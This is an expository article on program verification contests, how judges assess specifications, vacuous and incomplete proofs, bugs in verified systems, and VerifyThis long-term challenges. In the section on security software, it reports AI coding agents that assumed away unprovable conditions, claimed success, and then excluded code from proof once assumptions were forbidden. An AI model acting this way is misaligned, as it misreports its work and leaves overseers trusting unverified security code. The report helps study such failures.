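| Problem | Points |
|---|---|
| Sort an array of true and false values | 50 |
| Simplify expressions in a minimal programming language | 100 |
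| Store a queue in a circular array | 150 |
| Rebuild a tree from the depths of its leaves | 150 |
| Find the length of a shortest path in a network | 150 |

Each problem had subtasks, such as proving safety, termination and correct behaviour, and each subtask had its own points. The organisers stated the properties in English and standard mathematical notation, and had decided in advance how to treat some likely shortcuts. In the shortest-path problem, a team could get part of the points for proving that a path of the returned length exists without proving that it is the shortest.

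Two of the problems also included small test programs for the teams to verify. For the queue, the test creates a queue with room for two values, adds x and y, removes one value, adds z and removes the other two. The team had to prove that the values come out in the order x, y, z. Such a test, like other code that calls a verified procedure, can expose a specification that is too weak, such as one that requires only that "remove" make the queue shorter.

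Two teams scored the full 600 points, two scored 595 and two scored 590. Paskevich (2011), in *VSTTE 2012 Verification Competition*, had announced a prize for "the winner", but because the top scores were so close, the organisers awarded two gold, two silver and two bronze medals. The points set how much each task counted and produced a ranking that anyone could read, but the two best teams tied. A difference of five points in 600 is also so small that a judge's opinion of a single detail might have decided the colour of a medal.

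People also had to decide whether a team had earned the points for each subtask. Paskevich announced that the judges would consider accuracy, thoroughness, brevity and elegance, with clarity more important than brevity. He called a certain degree of subjectivity inevitable and "part of the game". In their slides on the contest, Filliâtre and colleagues state that the adequacy of a specification "cannot be judged mechanically". They proofread the code and specifications themselves. Unusual notation, file formats that people cannot easily read, and submissions that mixed code, specification and proof made this difficult. They had a month between the end of the contest and the announcement to the winner, whereas the judges at VerifyThis have a day.

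### Marking sheets at VerifyThis

VerifyThis judges have also tried to make their work more systematic. Drawing on the 2018 event, Huisman and colleagues advise future organisers to prepare a long list of checkboxes for each problem. Every problem produces some typical mistakes and some that only one team makes, so the judges should add to the list during the interviews and then go back to the teams they have already seen. The judges do not fix a score beforehand because they would have to know all the mistakes that matter before reading the solutions.

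In 2022 the judges did give marks. Farrell, Lammich and colleagues, in *VerifyThis 2022 Program Verification Competition*, describe a sheet with one mark for each task and half a mark for a partial solution. After adding up the marks, the judges looked more closely at the solutions and compared them with each other. This second step seems to have changed the result:

| Team | First challenge (5 tasks) | Second challenge (8 tasks) | Third challenge (6 tasks) | Prize |
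|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVL | at most 1.5 | 4 | 6 | joint second place |
| Acid Jazz | at most 1.5 | 3 | 3 | best overall team |

The scores for the first challenge follow from the published results, because the highest score was 2 and three other teams got it. Acid Jazz therefore had at most 7.5 marks in total and CIVL had at least 10, yet Acid Jazz won.

The third challenge, about a table in which several threads can store values at the same time without locks, shows what the marks left out. CIVL got full marks for a check that covered only two threads, each inserting two values. The number of possible states grows too fast for the tool to go much further. Acid Jazz used Viper, which can prove a property without such limits, but applied it to an abstract model instead of the full implementation. Farrell and colleagues say both approaches have advantages and disadvantages, which the judges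 had to consider to understand how deep each solution went. The organisers could have given half marks for limited checks, but they would also have had to decide how to mark a proof about an abstract model.

Farrell and colleagues also write that a third team, Soundproof, ranked highest on the second challenge, although they report that CIVL had the highest mark on it. Either the judges departed from the marks on that challenge too, or one of the two statements is a mistake.

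### Should judges rerun the tools?

In 2012 Huisman and colleagues discussed whether judges should rerun each solution in its own tool. They considered three possible reasons to do so: to catch cheating, to discover errors in the tool, and to find inadequate specifications. They were not worried about cheating, and considered inadequate specifications the most important reason.

Rerunning a proof does little to reveal an inadequate specification, since the tool will accept the proof again. Huisman and colleagues saw two ways the tool could still help. If it produces an explicit proof, the judges can inspect it. Otherwise, they can change part of the program or the specification and rerun the tool. If the proof still goes through, the changed part might contribute nothing. Huisman and colleagues add that a task has no canonical formalisation, so rerunning the tool cannot give a final verdict.

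Huisman and colleagues objected mainly to the effort of having judges run the teams' tools themselves. The judges would need to know in advance which tools the teams were going to use, and would have to install many of them, each with its own versions, plug-ins and supported systems. Huisman and colleagues therefore advised against it unless the judges doubted a solution or the tool could present the proof in a particularly helpful way. They thought web interfaces or ready-made virtual machines might make it easier in the future.

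The VSTTE 2012 judges ran the tools and inserted errors to see what would happen. They could do this because the rules required teams to use software that was freely available for non-commercial use and ran on ordinary Linux or Windows machines, and to send detailed instructions for repeating their proofs. Even so, Filliâtre and colleagues list installation problems among the difficulties of the evaluation. The judges had a month for this work, and they still had to proofread every specification.

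The proofs can be hard to inspect. Huisman and colleagues explain that an explicit proof usually contains too much detail for a reader to see the argument, while annotated code often does not show the argument's structure. If a tool works out a fact without showing it, such as why a loop terminates, a judge who does not know the tool may think the team has left a gap. Huisman and colleagues say that, in their experience, experts can still largely understand solutions in tools they do not use. They recommended that teams talk a judge through their solutions, as VerifyThis now has them do.

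### Bias and agreement among judges

The organisers acknowledge that their own views can influence the judging. Dross and colleagues say they tried to stay open to unexpected approaches, but that their background, knowledge and expectations may have biased their judging. Ernst and colleagues write that judges prefer certain tools even when they try to be impartial. They consider this especially relevant because the judges change every year and many are new to the role.

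The field is also small, and many judges and participants develop tools. In 2019 Marieke Huisman, who sat on the steering committee and co-wrote that year's report, was in one of the two teams that won the prize for a distinguished tool feature. According to Ernst and colleagues, the organisers invited for the year, rather than the committee, are responsible for the judging.

Ernst and colleagues suggested letting all participants help decide, for example by voting, to reduce the judges' influence. This would bring in people who know more of the tools. But participants would be voting on their competitors, and many would have a tool of their own in the contest.

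There seem to be no published data on how often VerifyThis judges agree. The closest evidence is a remark by Ernst and colleagues that choosing a winner is often straightforward, though some cases need more discussion and another careful look at the solutions. They have organised the event themselves, and their remark concerns only the top of the field, so judges could agree on the best team and still disagree about whether a particular specification is adequate.

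Measuring agreement between judges would not be difficult. Two judges could each fill in a marking sheet like the one from 2022 before discussing the solutions, and the organisers could then count how often their marks match. The organisers would have to do this at the event or keep the original submissions, because teams have typically revised the solutions in the public archive since the competition.

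## Can a program pass the proof checker and still be wrong?

It can, and this happened to two teams at VerifyThis 2019. They proved properties of programs that gave wrong answers, and their proof checkers correctly accepted the proofs.

### Nearest smaller values

The second challenge that year was about Cartesian trees, which arrange a sequence of numbers as a tree. Part A, a first step towards building one, asked for a program that finds the left neighbour of each position in a sequence, meaning the nearest earlier position holding a smaller value. In the sequence 4 7 8 1 2 3 9 5 6, counting positions from 1, the left neighbour of the 5 is position 6, which holds the 3. The 9 in between is too large. The 1 has no left neighbour, so the program writes 0.

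The task sheet, VerifyThis' *Cartesian Trees* (2019), gives an algorithm that goes through the sequence once. It keeps a stack, a pile of positions of which only the top one is within reach. With a few misprinted variable names corrected, it is:

```
stack := empty
for x := 1 to n:
    while stack is not empty and s[top] ≥ s[x]:
        remove top
    if stack is empty then left[x] := 0
    else                   left[x] := top
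    put x on the stack
```

The inner loop removes only positions that the program will never need again. Each removed position holds a value at least as large as s[x], so any later value larger than the removed one is also larger than s[x], and x is closer to it.

The teams had to prove three properties for every position i:

```
1. index:     left[i] < i
2. value:     s[left[i]] < s[i],  if left[i] is a valid position
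3. smallest:  no value from position left[i] + 1 up to i
              is smaller than s[i]
```

Both teams using Rocq replaced the loops with recursive functions, and both made the same mistake. When the inner loop stops, the top of the stack is the left neighbour of x. The program should only read it, but Dross and colleagues report that both teams' programs also removed it. The table shows the effect on the example.

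| x | s[x] | Correct left[x] | Correct stack afterwards | Faulty left[x] | Faulty stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 4, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 4, 5, 6, 8 | **0** | 8 |
| 9 | 6 | 8 | 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 8 | 9 |

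The correct output is 0 1 2 0 4 5 6 6 8, but the faulty program produces 0 1 2 0 4 5 6 0 8. At position 8, both programs remove the 9. The correct program then finds position 6 underneath, but the faulty program discarded position 6 one step earlier. Its stack never holds more than one position at the end of a pass, so it only compares each value with the one directly before it.

The faulty output satisfies the first property, since 0 is less than 8. It also satisfies the second, which applies only where left[i] is a valid position, and 0 is not. It violates only the third, because left[8] = 0 requires that no value in the first eight positions be smaller than 5, and 4, 1, 2 and 3 all are.

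The faulty program has the first two properties on every other input too. It has the first because everything on the stack is an earlier position, and the second because the inner loop stops only when the stack is empty or the top value is smaller than s[x]. Neither argument depends on what happens to the top position afterwards. A program that wrote 0 everywhere would also pass, like the sorting program that overwrites its array with zeros.

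To prove the third property, a team needs an invariant about what is still on the stack. In an Isabelle solution from the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Challenge2A*, the invariant is that the stack holds, from the top down, the previous position, its left neighbour, that neighbour's left neighbour, and so on. Just before position 8, these are 7, 6, 5 and 4. The faulty program breaks this invariant after its second pass, when the stack holds only 2 instead of 2 and 1. A team that tried to prove the invariant would have got stuck there and probably found the mistake.

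### What the teams had proved

Jacques-Henri Jourdan and Glen Mével, one of the two Rocq teams, stated and proved the first two properties. Jasper Hugunin, who competed alone as Coinductive Sorcery, stated both but did not prove them in time. According to Dross and colleagues, neither team noticed the mistake. Neither could prove the third property, because their recursive functions did not pass along enough information about earlier values to express the invariant.

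The Refiners, Peter Lammich and Simon Wimmer, had a different problem. They worked in Isabelle and also proved the first two properties but not the third. Their program followed the organisers' algorithm closely, but their encoding implied that no value ever has a smaller one to its left. They had stated both proved properties as conditionals, "if position i has a left neighbour, then …", and in their program the condition never held.

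Logicians call such a proof vacuous. The statement "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so if A is never true, the statement is true whatever B is, and a proof checker has to accept it. The Refiners could have proved in the same way that every left neighbour is larger than a million. The proofs by Jourdan and Mével were not vacuous, because their program did find left neighbours, and those it found were earlier and smaller, as claimed.

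The Refiners found their error while revising their solution after the event. They corrected the program and reran the old proofs. Only the proof of the first property worked unchanged, although the reasoning behind the other proof was the same.

Four teams proved only the first two properties, and two of them had a wrong program. David Cok proved all three with OpenJML. The Eindhoven team also checked all three with its model checker, but only for sequences of up to six elements, each with four possible values. Even that limited check would have exposed the Rocq teams' mistake, which their proofs of the first two properties for all inputs had missed. For the sequence 1 3 2, the correct output is 0 1 1, but the faulty program returns 0 1 0.

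An ordinary test would also have revealed the errors. The task sheet prints the example sequence with its correct output, and running either wrong program once on that sequence would have given a different output. The corrected solution in the Archive of Formal Proofs ends with such a test.

The judges apparently did not find the error from the team's form or interview either. They may have concentrated on what was missing, since the third property was plainly unproved. The Refiners won the prize for best overall team, and Dross and colleagues credit the team itself with finding the error afterwards.

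Teams are more likely to notice a mistake in a specification when it demands too much than when it demands too little. In the first challenge of 2019, the KIV team, like some others, believed that rising and falling segments must alternate. KIV's *VerifyThis Competition 2019* describes how the team got close to a solution at the event and then found out that the task did not require this. After correcting the definitions, they finished the proof in half an hour. The organisers' algorithm does not meet the extra requirement, so no proof that included it could have succeeded. Leaving out a requirement does not block a proof in this way and usually makes it easier.

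### Security software written by AI agents

The contest teams knew that they had not finished. Outside contests, people may take a program with no unproved conditions to be done. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes a large recent example from the German security company secunet. He had AI coding agents, first GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, write cryptographic and network software in SPARK. A human supervisor chose the direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, specifications or proof steps. The collection has about 77,700 lines, and SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 verification conditions. (About a tenth of the conditions belong to one module whose code people had written.)

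These conditions cover very different properties. For standard hash functions, the AES cipher and X25519 (a method for agreeing on a secret key), GNATprove showed that the code computes the function defined by a mathematical model. For the network protocols and the newer schemes designed to resist quantum computers, it showed little more than the absence of runtime errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array, and a program without such errors can still compute something entirely wrong.

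Philipp reports two wrong programs that passed, and two ways in which the agent got around the verifier:

| What went wrong | Why GNATprove did not object | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The SSH program combined the ingredients of its keys in the wrong order | Nobody had stated how to compute the keys | Exchanging data with OpenSSH |
| The FrodoKEM program encoded messages correctly only for the smallest variant | GNATprove had checked only for run-time errors | Published test values for the larger variants |
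| The agent declared conditions it could not prove to be assumptions | GNATprove accepts assumptions without proof | Human review |
| The agent excluded parts of the code from the proof | GNATprove skips excluded code | Human review |

SSH is a protocol for logging in to other computers securely. Under the standard, both sides compute their encryption keys by hashing K, H, X and a session identifier, in that order. The agent put X before H. The connection seemed to work at first because the opening steps depend only on H. The first encrypted packet then failed because the program and OpenSSH, a widely used SSH implementation, had computed different keys. A one-line postcondition could have specified the correct order.

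FrodoKEM is a method for sending a secret key, and it should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The agent's program always packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest variant but wrong for the larger ones. The smallest variant passed its published tests. Philipp classifies this as a case of a correct proof of a wrong specification. But his overview lists only freedom from run-time errors as proved for FrodoKEM, so there seems to have been no specification of the encoded message. If so, the cause was the same as for SSH.

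The assumptions are more like The Refiners' problem. SPARK lets a programmer insert a statement that the prover must take as true. During its first attempt at ML-KEM, another quantum-resistant scheme, the agent used such statements to bypass conditions it could not prove, and then reported success. GNATprove had shown only that the code is right if the assumptions hold, and any proof that relies on a false assumption establishes nothing. Philipp forbade the practice in the agent's instructions. The agent then switched off the proof for many parts of the code. Philipp could not forbid that too, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof, so someone has to decide whether each exclusion is legitimate.

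A program can also return the right result for every input and still reveal a secret key through how long it takes to run. Even a complete specification of inputs and outputs does not cover timing, so Philipp tested the timing of several modules separately.

All this comes from one engineer's report on his own project, and the two wrong programs are the ones his tests happened to expose. He did not separately audit the tests the agent wrote, and he warns that an agent can build the same wrong assumption into a program and its tests. OpenSSH was a useful check because other people wrote it from the same standard.

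A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write a comparable FrodoKEM program and prove it free of run-time errors. With the agent, the same job took about six hours of supervision, though Philipp points out that this is a single comparison. The agent took over the programming and proving, and he sees reviewing the specification against the standard as the main task left for humans.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

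The problem is older than AI-written code. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. Researchers had used Dafny or Rocq to prove that the copies stay consistent in a precisely defined sense. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading and testing the code, and found 16 bugs.

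| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Connection to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

Most of the eleven bugs in the first row come from wrong assumptions about the environment the program runs in. Chapar's theorem was true for a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. When a message arrived twice, the server applied it twice, and an old value could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's proof did not cover memory use, and a function generated from its verified code ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

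The bugs in the tools affected the checking itself. The program that ran Dafny for IronFleet read only the first line of Dafny's report, so it missed a later line stating that the prover had crashed. Another bug made the prover supplied with IronFleet crash at the start. Together, the two bugs made the tools report every program as verified, even one that asserted something false. Somebody therefore still has to make sure that the mechanical check has run. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the core of the verifier, the part that reasons about proofs.

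One of the two specification bugs resembles a vacuous proof. A test program for Chapar was supposed to check that anyone who sees the message "Uploaded" can also see the photo. By mistake, it read the message and then checked that the message was not empty. That check can never fail, so the verifier confirmed it without proving anything about the photo.

The other concerned IronFleet. A client that gets no answer resends its request, and the server should not carry out the same request twice. IronFleet's program handled this correctly, but the specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that the server no longer recognised repeated requests, and it still passed verification. They also proved in Dafny that the specification allowed a single request to a counter to leave it at any value.

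IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug. They understood the consistency property they had set out to prove as not including protection against repeated requests, which the application using their library could provide. They said they had known about the omission, and they added a comment to the code. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because most applications expect this protection from such a library. Since both groups agreed about what the specification required, their disagreement was about the intent, which a proof checker cannot settle.

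The proofs still have value. Fonseca and colleagues looked for errors in the verified systems' protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement, and found none. They counted twelve such errors in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, but they warn against comparing the numbers directly because those systems are much larger and have many more users. Almost all the bugs they did find in the verified systems were outside what the proofs covered. The proofs in Philipp's project covered less, so the main computation could contain errors too.

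### Would a fuller specification have helped?

A defender of formal proof can rightly reply that all this is an argument for better specifications. With the third property, the checker would have rejected the Rocq teams' program, and with one more postcondition it would have rejected the SSH keys. The verifiers worked correctly in both cases.

But somebody first has to notice that a property is missing. This was easy in the contest because the organisers, who already understood the problem, had listed the third property on the task sheet, and the teams only lacked the time to prove it. Nobody had prepared such a list for the SSH program, and a failed connection revealed the omission. IronFleet's developers knew what was missing, but Fonseca and colleagues, who were looking for such gaps, write that it was not obvious to them at first.

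It is also hard to tell when a specification is complete. The organisers' three properties do not quite determine the output, although they seem to. A program that writes −1 instead of 0 when there is no left neighbour satisfies all three. The first holds because −1 is less than i, the second does not apply, and the third still means that there is no smaller value to the left. This would be harmless in most programs, but one that tests for 0 would go wrong. The corrected Isabelle solution avoids this by using a separate value, "None", and requiring it exactly when no earlier value is smaller.

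Whoever adds the missing property must also get it right independently of the program. In Philipp's project, the agent wrote both the code and the specifications. If it had misread the SSH standard, it could have put the same wrong order into the postcondition, and the proof would have succeeded. He proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their texts, which would make the proofs for both of his wrong programs fail. One group of experts could also review a specification once for everyone who uses it, though they would still have to judge whether it matches the standard's purpose.

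Verifying more of the system can help too. If a team had used the faulty left neighbours to build the tree in part B, the 5 in the example would have had no smaller value on either side. The rule on the task sheet would then make the 5 the root of the tree, but the 1 is already the root. The proof that the result is a single tree would have failed, and the team would have had to look for the reason. Fonseca and colleagues recommend verifying the applications that use libraries like IronFleet's, but add that the top-most specification could still be wrong, since no further proof depends on it.

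## What changes when teams have months and a real system to specify?

At the onsite competition, a team has 90 minutes to verify a short algorithm. In August 2019, Marieke Huisman, Raúl Monti, Mattias Ulbrich and Alexander Weigl launched a long-term challenge, which gave teams about half a year to work on the same real software. *The VerifyThis Collaborative Long Term Challenge* explains that short contests cannot show whether verification works for software of industrial size. The organizers also wanted the developers of verification tools, who mostly work in isolation, to build on each other's results. For example, one team might prove that a system's protocol is correct, and another that the program follows the protocol.

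A ranking would have discouraged this, so the challenge has no winner. A ranking would also have been hard to justify, because teams choose which properties to work on, and there is no obvious way to compare a proof about privacy with a proof that every request terminates.

The organisers looked for open-source software that people use, with a simple core and parts that teams could verify separately. They rejected Bouncy Castle, a cryptographic library, partly because cryptographic algorithms are hard to specify. They rejected Apache Hadoop, which spreads computations over many machines, because it was unclear what anyone would want to prove about it. The challenge therefore started with a system whose intended behaviour is easier to state than that of most systems.

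### Hagrid

Sending an encrypted e-mail requires the recipient's public key, and a key server is a public directory of such keys. An older, widely used server let anyone publish a key for any address and set no limit on the amount of data. An attacker could publish a false key in someone else's name, or so many large keys that e-mail programs had trouble processing them. The server's replacement, Hagrid, consists of about 6,000 lines of Rust. It publishes or removes a key only after someone submits a secret code that Hagrid sends to the e-mail address.

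The organisers suggested several missions, such as proving that the server never crashes, that its operations have the right effects, that it protects privacy and that nobody can predict the codes. Mission 0 was to find properties worth proving. Teams could work on Hagrid's own code, write a simpler server or build an abstract model. The organisers also invited teams to explain why their specification captured the requirements, or where it deviated from them.

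Huisman, Monti and colleagues (2020) collected five contributions in *VerifyThis Long-term Challenge 2020*. None of them verified Hagrid's Rust code. Three teams wrote and verified small servers of their own:

| | KeY | Why3 | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Two versions in Java, without a network connection | Prototype with a command-line interface | Prototype with a web interface |
| Proved | Effects of each operation, no run-time exceptions, termination | Effects of each operation, no run-time errors, termination | The same, for 500 of 1,300 lines |
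| Simplified or left out | Addresses and keys are whole numbers, codes never expire | Unverified file storage, one request at a time | Data only in memory, unverified web code, no confirmation e-mails |

All three teams specified the operations by their effects on an abstract database. The KeY team's simpler version, which could store at most 1,024 users, had 69 lines of code and 82 lines of specification, and KeY proved it without help. The second, more modular version had 146 lines of code and 262 lines of specification, and the team had to carry out 89 proof steps by hand. The team represented addresses as numbers rather than strings because strings are objects in Java, and proofs about objects also have to show which parts of memory stay the same.

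For the Why3 team, the hardest part was server startup. The program has to read its stored data from disk and check that the data satisfy the invariant that all the other proofs rely on. Startup was also the only part with loops.

With the extra time, teams built running prototypes but not a verified Hagrid. The Why3 team, which had few people available, wrote that anyone who wanted a verified alternative with all the required guarantees should first plan for a lot of staff time.

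### Who may publish a key?

The point of the confirmation codes is that only the owner of an e-mail address may publish or remove its key. This is easy to understand, but the server has no record of who owns an address. A specification has to express the rule through things the server can store and check. In simplified form, the organisers' requirements for publishing a key are:

```
add(e, k) returns c
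    ensures  c is not the code of another pending request
    ensures  pending'   = pending plus (c, e, k)
    ensures  published' = published

confirm(c)
    if pending contains (c, e, k):
        ensures  published' = published plus (e, k)
        ensures  pending'   = pending without (c, e, k)
    otherwise:
        ensures  nothing changes
```

Here e is an address, k a key and c a code. A prime marks the value after the operation. Removing a key works the same way, with its own code.

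If the directory starts out empty, a team can prove from these contracts that a key appears under an address only after somebody has submitted a code issued for that address and key. To get from "somebody" to "the owner", it needs three more claims:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Somebody submitted a code issued for this address and key | A proof about the operations above |
| The server sent the code only to this address | A proof, if it covers the part that sends e-mails |
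| Nobody guessed the code | An argument about probability |
| Only the owner can read e-mails sent to this address | An assumption |

No proof about the server can remove the assumption in the last row, because the server can test only whether someone can read the confirmation e-mail. An employer with access to staff mailboxes would pass this test, and so would a thief who has broken into the account. A team could define the owner as whoever can read the e-mails, which makes the last claim true by definition but counts the thief as an owner. Or it could keep the ordinary meaning and state the assumption. Ernst and Rieger, who modeled the server in the programming language Scala, assumed that all communication is secure and that an attacker cannot guess the codes.

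The SPARK prototype shows why the second claim matters. To keep the setup simple, the team displayed the confirmation link in the browser instead of sending it by e-mail. Anyone could therefore publish a key for any address, although all the proofs were valid. The contract for "add" only requires the operation to return a code to its caller, and does not restrict what the caller does with the code. The team acknowledged that a production version would have to change this, but a reader could not detect the problem from the proved contracts alone.

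The contracts do not support the third claim either. They require each code to be new, but not unpredictable. A server that issued the codes 1, 2, 3 and so on would satisfy them, and an attacker could guess a code and confirm a request without seeing the e-mail. An ordinary postcondition cannot rule this out because it describes a single run of an operation, and nobody can tell from a single code whether the server chose it at random. The SPARK and Why3 teams left randomness out.

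Teams also had to decide how long a code stays valid. The organisers wrote of a code "recently issued", and the KeY team tried to add a time limit. This was easy to program but hard to specify, because the precondition applies when the operation starts, and a code that is valid then might expire before the program reads the clock a moment later. The team dropped the time limit, so somebody who gains access to an old mailbox could find a forgotten e-mail and use the code in it.

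The organisers had not settled what should happen when requests overlap. Their postcondition for "add" contains the unfinished sentence "If a request is pending for (e, k), ...". The KeY team's simpler version keeps only the latest request, so asking for a deletion cancels a pending addition. If strangers can ask for deletions, they might stop an owner from ever publishing a new key. This would not break the ownership rule, which restricts who may publish a key but does not guarantee that the owner can.

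A PGP key can also list several addresses. An attacker can upload a key that lists both his own address and Alice's, then confirm only his own. If the server returns the whole key to anyone who looks up the attacker, it also publishes Alice's address as one of the key's identities. The contracts above permit this because they treat a key as a single item with no contents. Ernst and Rieger therefore gave each key a set of addresses and required the server to show only the confirmed ones.

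Their specification is also closer to the original rule because it uses a history of uploads, confirmations and removals to determine which addresses and keys other people should be able to see. But Ernst and Rieger checked this on randomly generated histories and did not prove it. The three teams with proofs had proved narrower statements. Ernst, Murray and Tiwari had started using the SecC verifier to prove what an attacker can learn from the server, but had not finished when the proceedings appeared.

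### The Casino contract

From September 2021 to February 2023, the group held five online meetings about a much smaller program, a casino that runs as a smart contract. A smart contract is stored on a blockchain, where it can receive and pay out money and its authors can't change it afterwards. *Isabelle/Solidity* (Ahmed and Marmsoler, 2025) describes the rules. The operator puts money into a pot, chooses a secret number and stores its hash, a kind of fingerprint that commits the operator to the number without revealing it. A player bets at most the amount in the pot and guesses heads or tails. The operator then reveals the number, and even means heads while odd means tails. A player who guessed right gets twice the bet. Otherwise, the bet goes into the pot.

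The organisers asked participants to sketch a specification in whatever formalism they liked. The minutes of the December 2021 meeting, published by VerifyThis (2021), compare five attempts:

| Tool or language | What the model covered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Uppaal | Whether every bet is eventually decided | Very few participants and fixed bets |
| TLA | Almost the whole program, for bets of any size | The tool could not check it |
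| solc-verify | The effect of each function | Ignored calls that the blockchain cancels |
| VerCors | Pot plus bet equals the contract's balance | Could not show that a game ever ends |
| Event-B | No money gets lost | The specification almost repeated the program |

The Uppaal model showed that a bet can remain undecided forever if one of the participants quits. The VerCors equation still holds when this happens, because the money remains in the contract and the sums are right. Mohajerani, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) found a related problem in *Modeling and Security Verification of State-Based Smart Contracts*. The recipient of a payment may itself be a smart contract, and it can refuse the money. A winner who does this gives up a small prize, but the game cannot finish, and the operator's pot may stay locked in the casino forever. Mohajerani and colleagues showed that an improved version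 does not have this problem.

Ahmed and Marmsoler later verified a version of the casino in Isabelle. They wanted to ensure that the contract always has enough money to pay the player. While a bet is open, their invariant requires the balance to be at least the pot plus the bet, and the bet to be no larger than the pot. At other times, the balance must be at least the pot. For the function that decides the bet, they also proved that the game returns to its idle state. But in the code they print, the winning case runs as follows:

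```
pot := pot - bet
bet := 0
transfer bet × 2 to the player
```

The program sets the bet to zero before it calculates the prize, so the winner gets nothing. Suppose the pot is 100 and the bet is 10, so the balance is 110. After a win, the pot is 90, the bet is 0, and the program transfers 0 instead of 20. The balance is still 110, more than the 90 the invariant requires, and the game is idle, so both proved properties hold. The current version of the proof, *Theory Casino*, has these two steps in the same order.

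The invariant ensures that the casino *can* pay, as Ahmed and Marmsoler intended, but their description of the game also requires it to pay. A postcondition that the player receives twice the bet would have exposed the mistake. The equation from the VerCors model would have exposed it too, because 110 is not 90 plus 0. The group had discussed that equation more than three years earlier, but a better property written for another tool does not automatically become part of an Isabelle proof.

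At the last meeting, Marco Eilers and Alexander Summers presented a different way to specify the casino, according to VerifyThis' *Finalisation of the Casino Example* (2023). Their verifier, 2Vyper, tracks who owns money as well as who holds it. A specification that makes the winner the owner of the prize could expose a casino that keeps it. They also discussed when an invariant has to hold. During a payment, the recipient's program can call back into the casino, so the invariant has to hold then as well as when a function finishes.

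### A replacement for memcached

The second large system is memcached, which websites use to keep frequently needed data in memory. Its users include Google, Amazon and Facebook. In April 2023, Gidon Ernst and Alexander Weigl proposed a verified "drop-in replacement" for it. Their slides, *Proposal* (2023), summarize this as a map from keys to entries plus "glue code". Their longer description, *2nd VerifyThis Long-term Challenge*, explains that a map is not an adequate specification because a cache may also discard entries on its own.

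A key here is a name under which a client stores data. The communication protocol has commands to store, read, change and delete entries. A specification must cover many details, such as the 250-byte limit on keys and the rule that subtracting more than a stored number's value gives zero. The server treats an expiry time of up to 2,592,000 seconds (30 days) as counting from now, and a larger number as a calendar date. A specification must therefore state when the server checks whether an entry has expired, which raises the KeY team's clock problem again.

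Suppose two memcached clients both read the number 5 and each wants to add 1. If both write 6, one of the additions is lost. To prevent this, the server gives each entry a serial number that changes whenever the entry does. A client can send this number with the new value, and the server stores the value only if the serial number is still current. The specification has to guarantee that nothing else can change the entry between the server's comparison and its write.

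The hardest part to specify is probably eviction, where the server discards entries when it runs short of memory. In Ernst and Weigl's example, a client can retrieve an entry until it expires and not afterwards, unless someone overwrites it or the server evicts it for lack of memory. This requirement is too weak if the specification doesn't define a lack of memory, because a server could reply "stored" to every request, discard the data at once and still satisfy it.

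A stricter specification could require the server to evict the entry that has gone unused longest. But memcached groups entries by size and has had two eviction schemes. The older one keeps a list for each group, and the newer one moves unused entries from a "hot" to a "warm" and then a "cold" area. A specification that followed either scheme exactly would be too strong, because it would reject alternatives that serve websites equally well. The right specification lies somewhere between too weak and too strong, depending on what the websites need.

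Ernst and Weigl define a drop-in replacement only as one that is compatible at the interface, for a significant subset of the features. One way to make this precise is to consider every possible exchange of requests and replies, with their times:

```
exchanges(new server)  ⊆  exchanges(specification)
```

The new server may then do only what the specification allows. A server that never replies would meet this condition, because it never gives a wrong answer, so the definition also has to require a reply to every valid request. The definition does not cover internal storage, which teams were free to organise differently.

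A definition of correctness depends on the accuracy of the model or description it refers to. Ernst and Weigl wrote two executable models of memcached, in Python and Java, and warn that they may not be entirely faithful to the original. Their written description also has small mistakes. The grammar for requests puts an expiry time after the commands "get" and "gets", but in the sample session the keys follow directly. The grammar also omits the commands for adding to and subtracting from a number, which the session uses. A server proved to follow this grammar exactly would therefore reject the organisers' own example.

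Participants do not seem to have published any solutions. The organisers had planned meetings for 2023 and 2024 and a conference track in autumn 2024 to close the challenge. As of June 2026, the VerifyThis website still named memcached as the current challenge and listed no results. Its *Timeline* shows no newer challenge, only a meeting on memcached in January 2024 and then a series of talks on languages for writing contracts. It is hard to tell whether the task was too large or people were busy with other things.

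### Assessment without a score

Long-term challenges have no counterpart to the onsite interviews and prizes. For Hagrid, the teams wrote short reports and presented them at an online workshop in April 2020, which more than 30 people attended. The SPARK and Why3 teams stated which of the listed missions they had addressed. Participants compared the approaches, discussed how these might benefit from each other, and concluded that the work should continue.

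This was useful for finding gaps, and the reports openly describe what the teams left out. But the teams mostly assessed themselves, and the organisers published no verdict on whether any of the specifications was adequate. The organisers had several months and could have examined the specifications much more thoroughly than onsite judges can in a day, but they had little reason to because the challenge had no winner.

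### Can teams combine their specifications?

The teams collaborated little at first. Huisman and colleagues report that participants used the mailing list less than expected and produced no new ideas for combining tools before the workshop. They think more meetings along the way would have helped. The clearest case of reuse was the SecC project, which started from Ernst and Rieger's Scala model, but Ernst was on both teams. At the workshop, participants saw that the teams working on proofs could adopt the idea of recording the history of requests.

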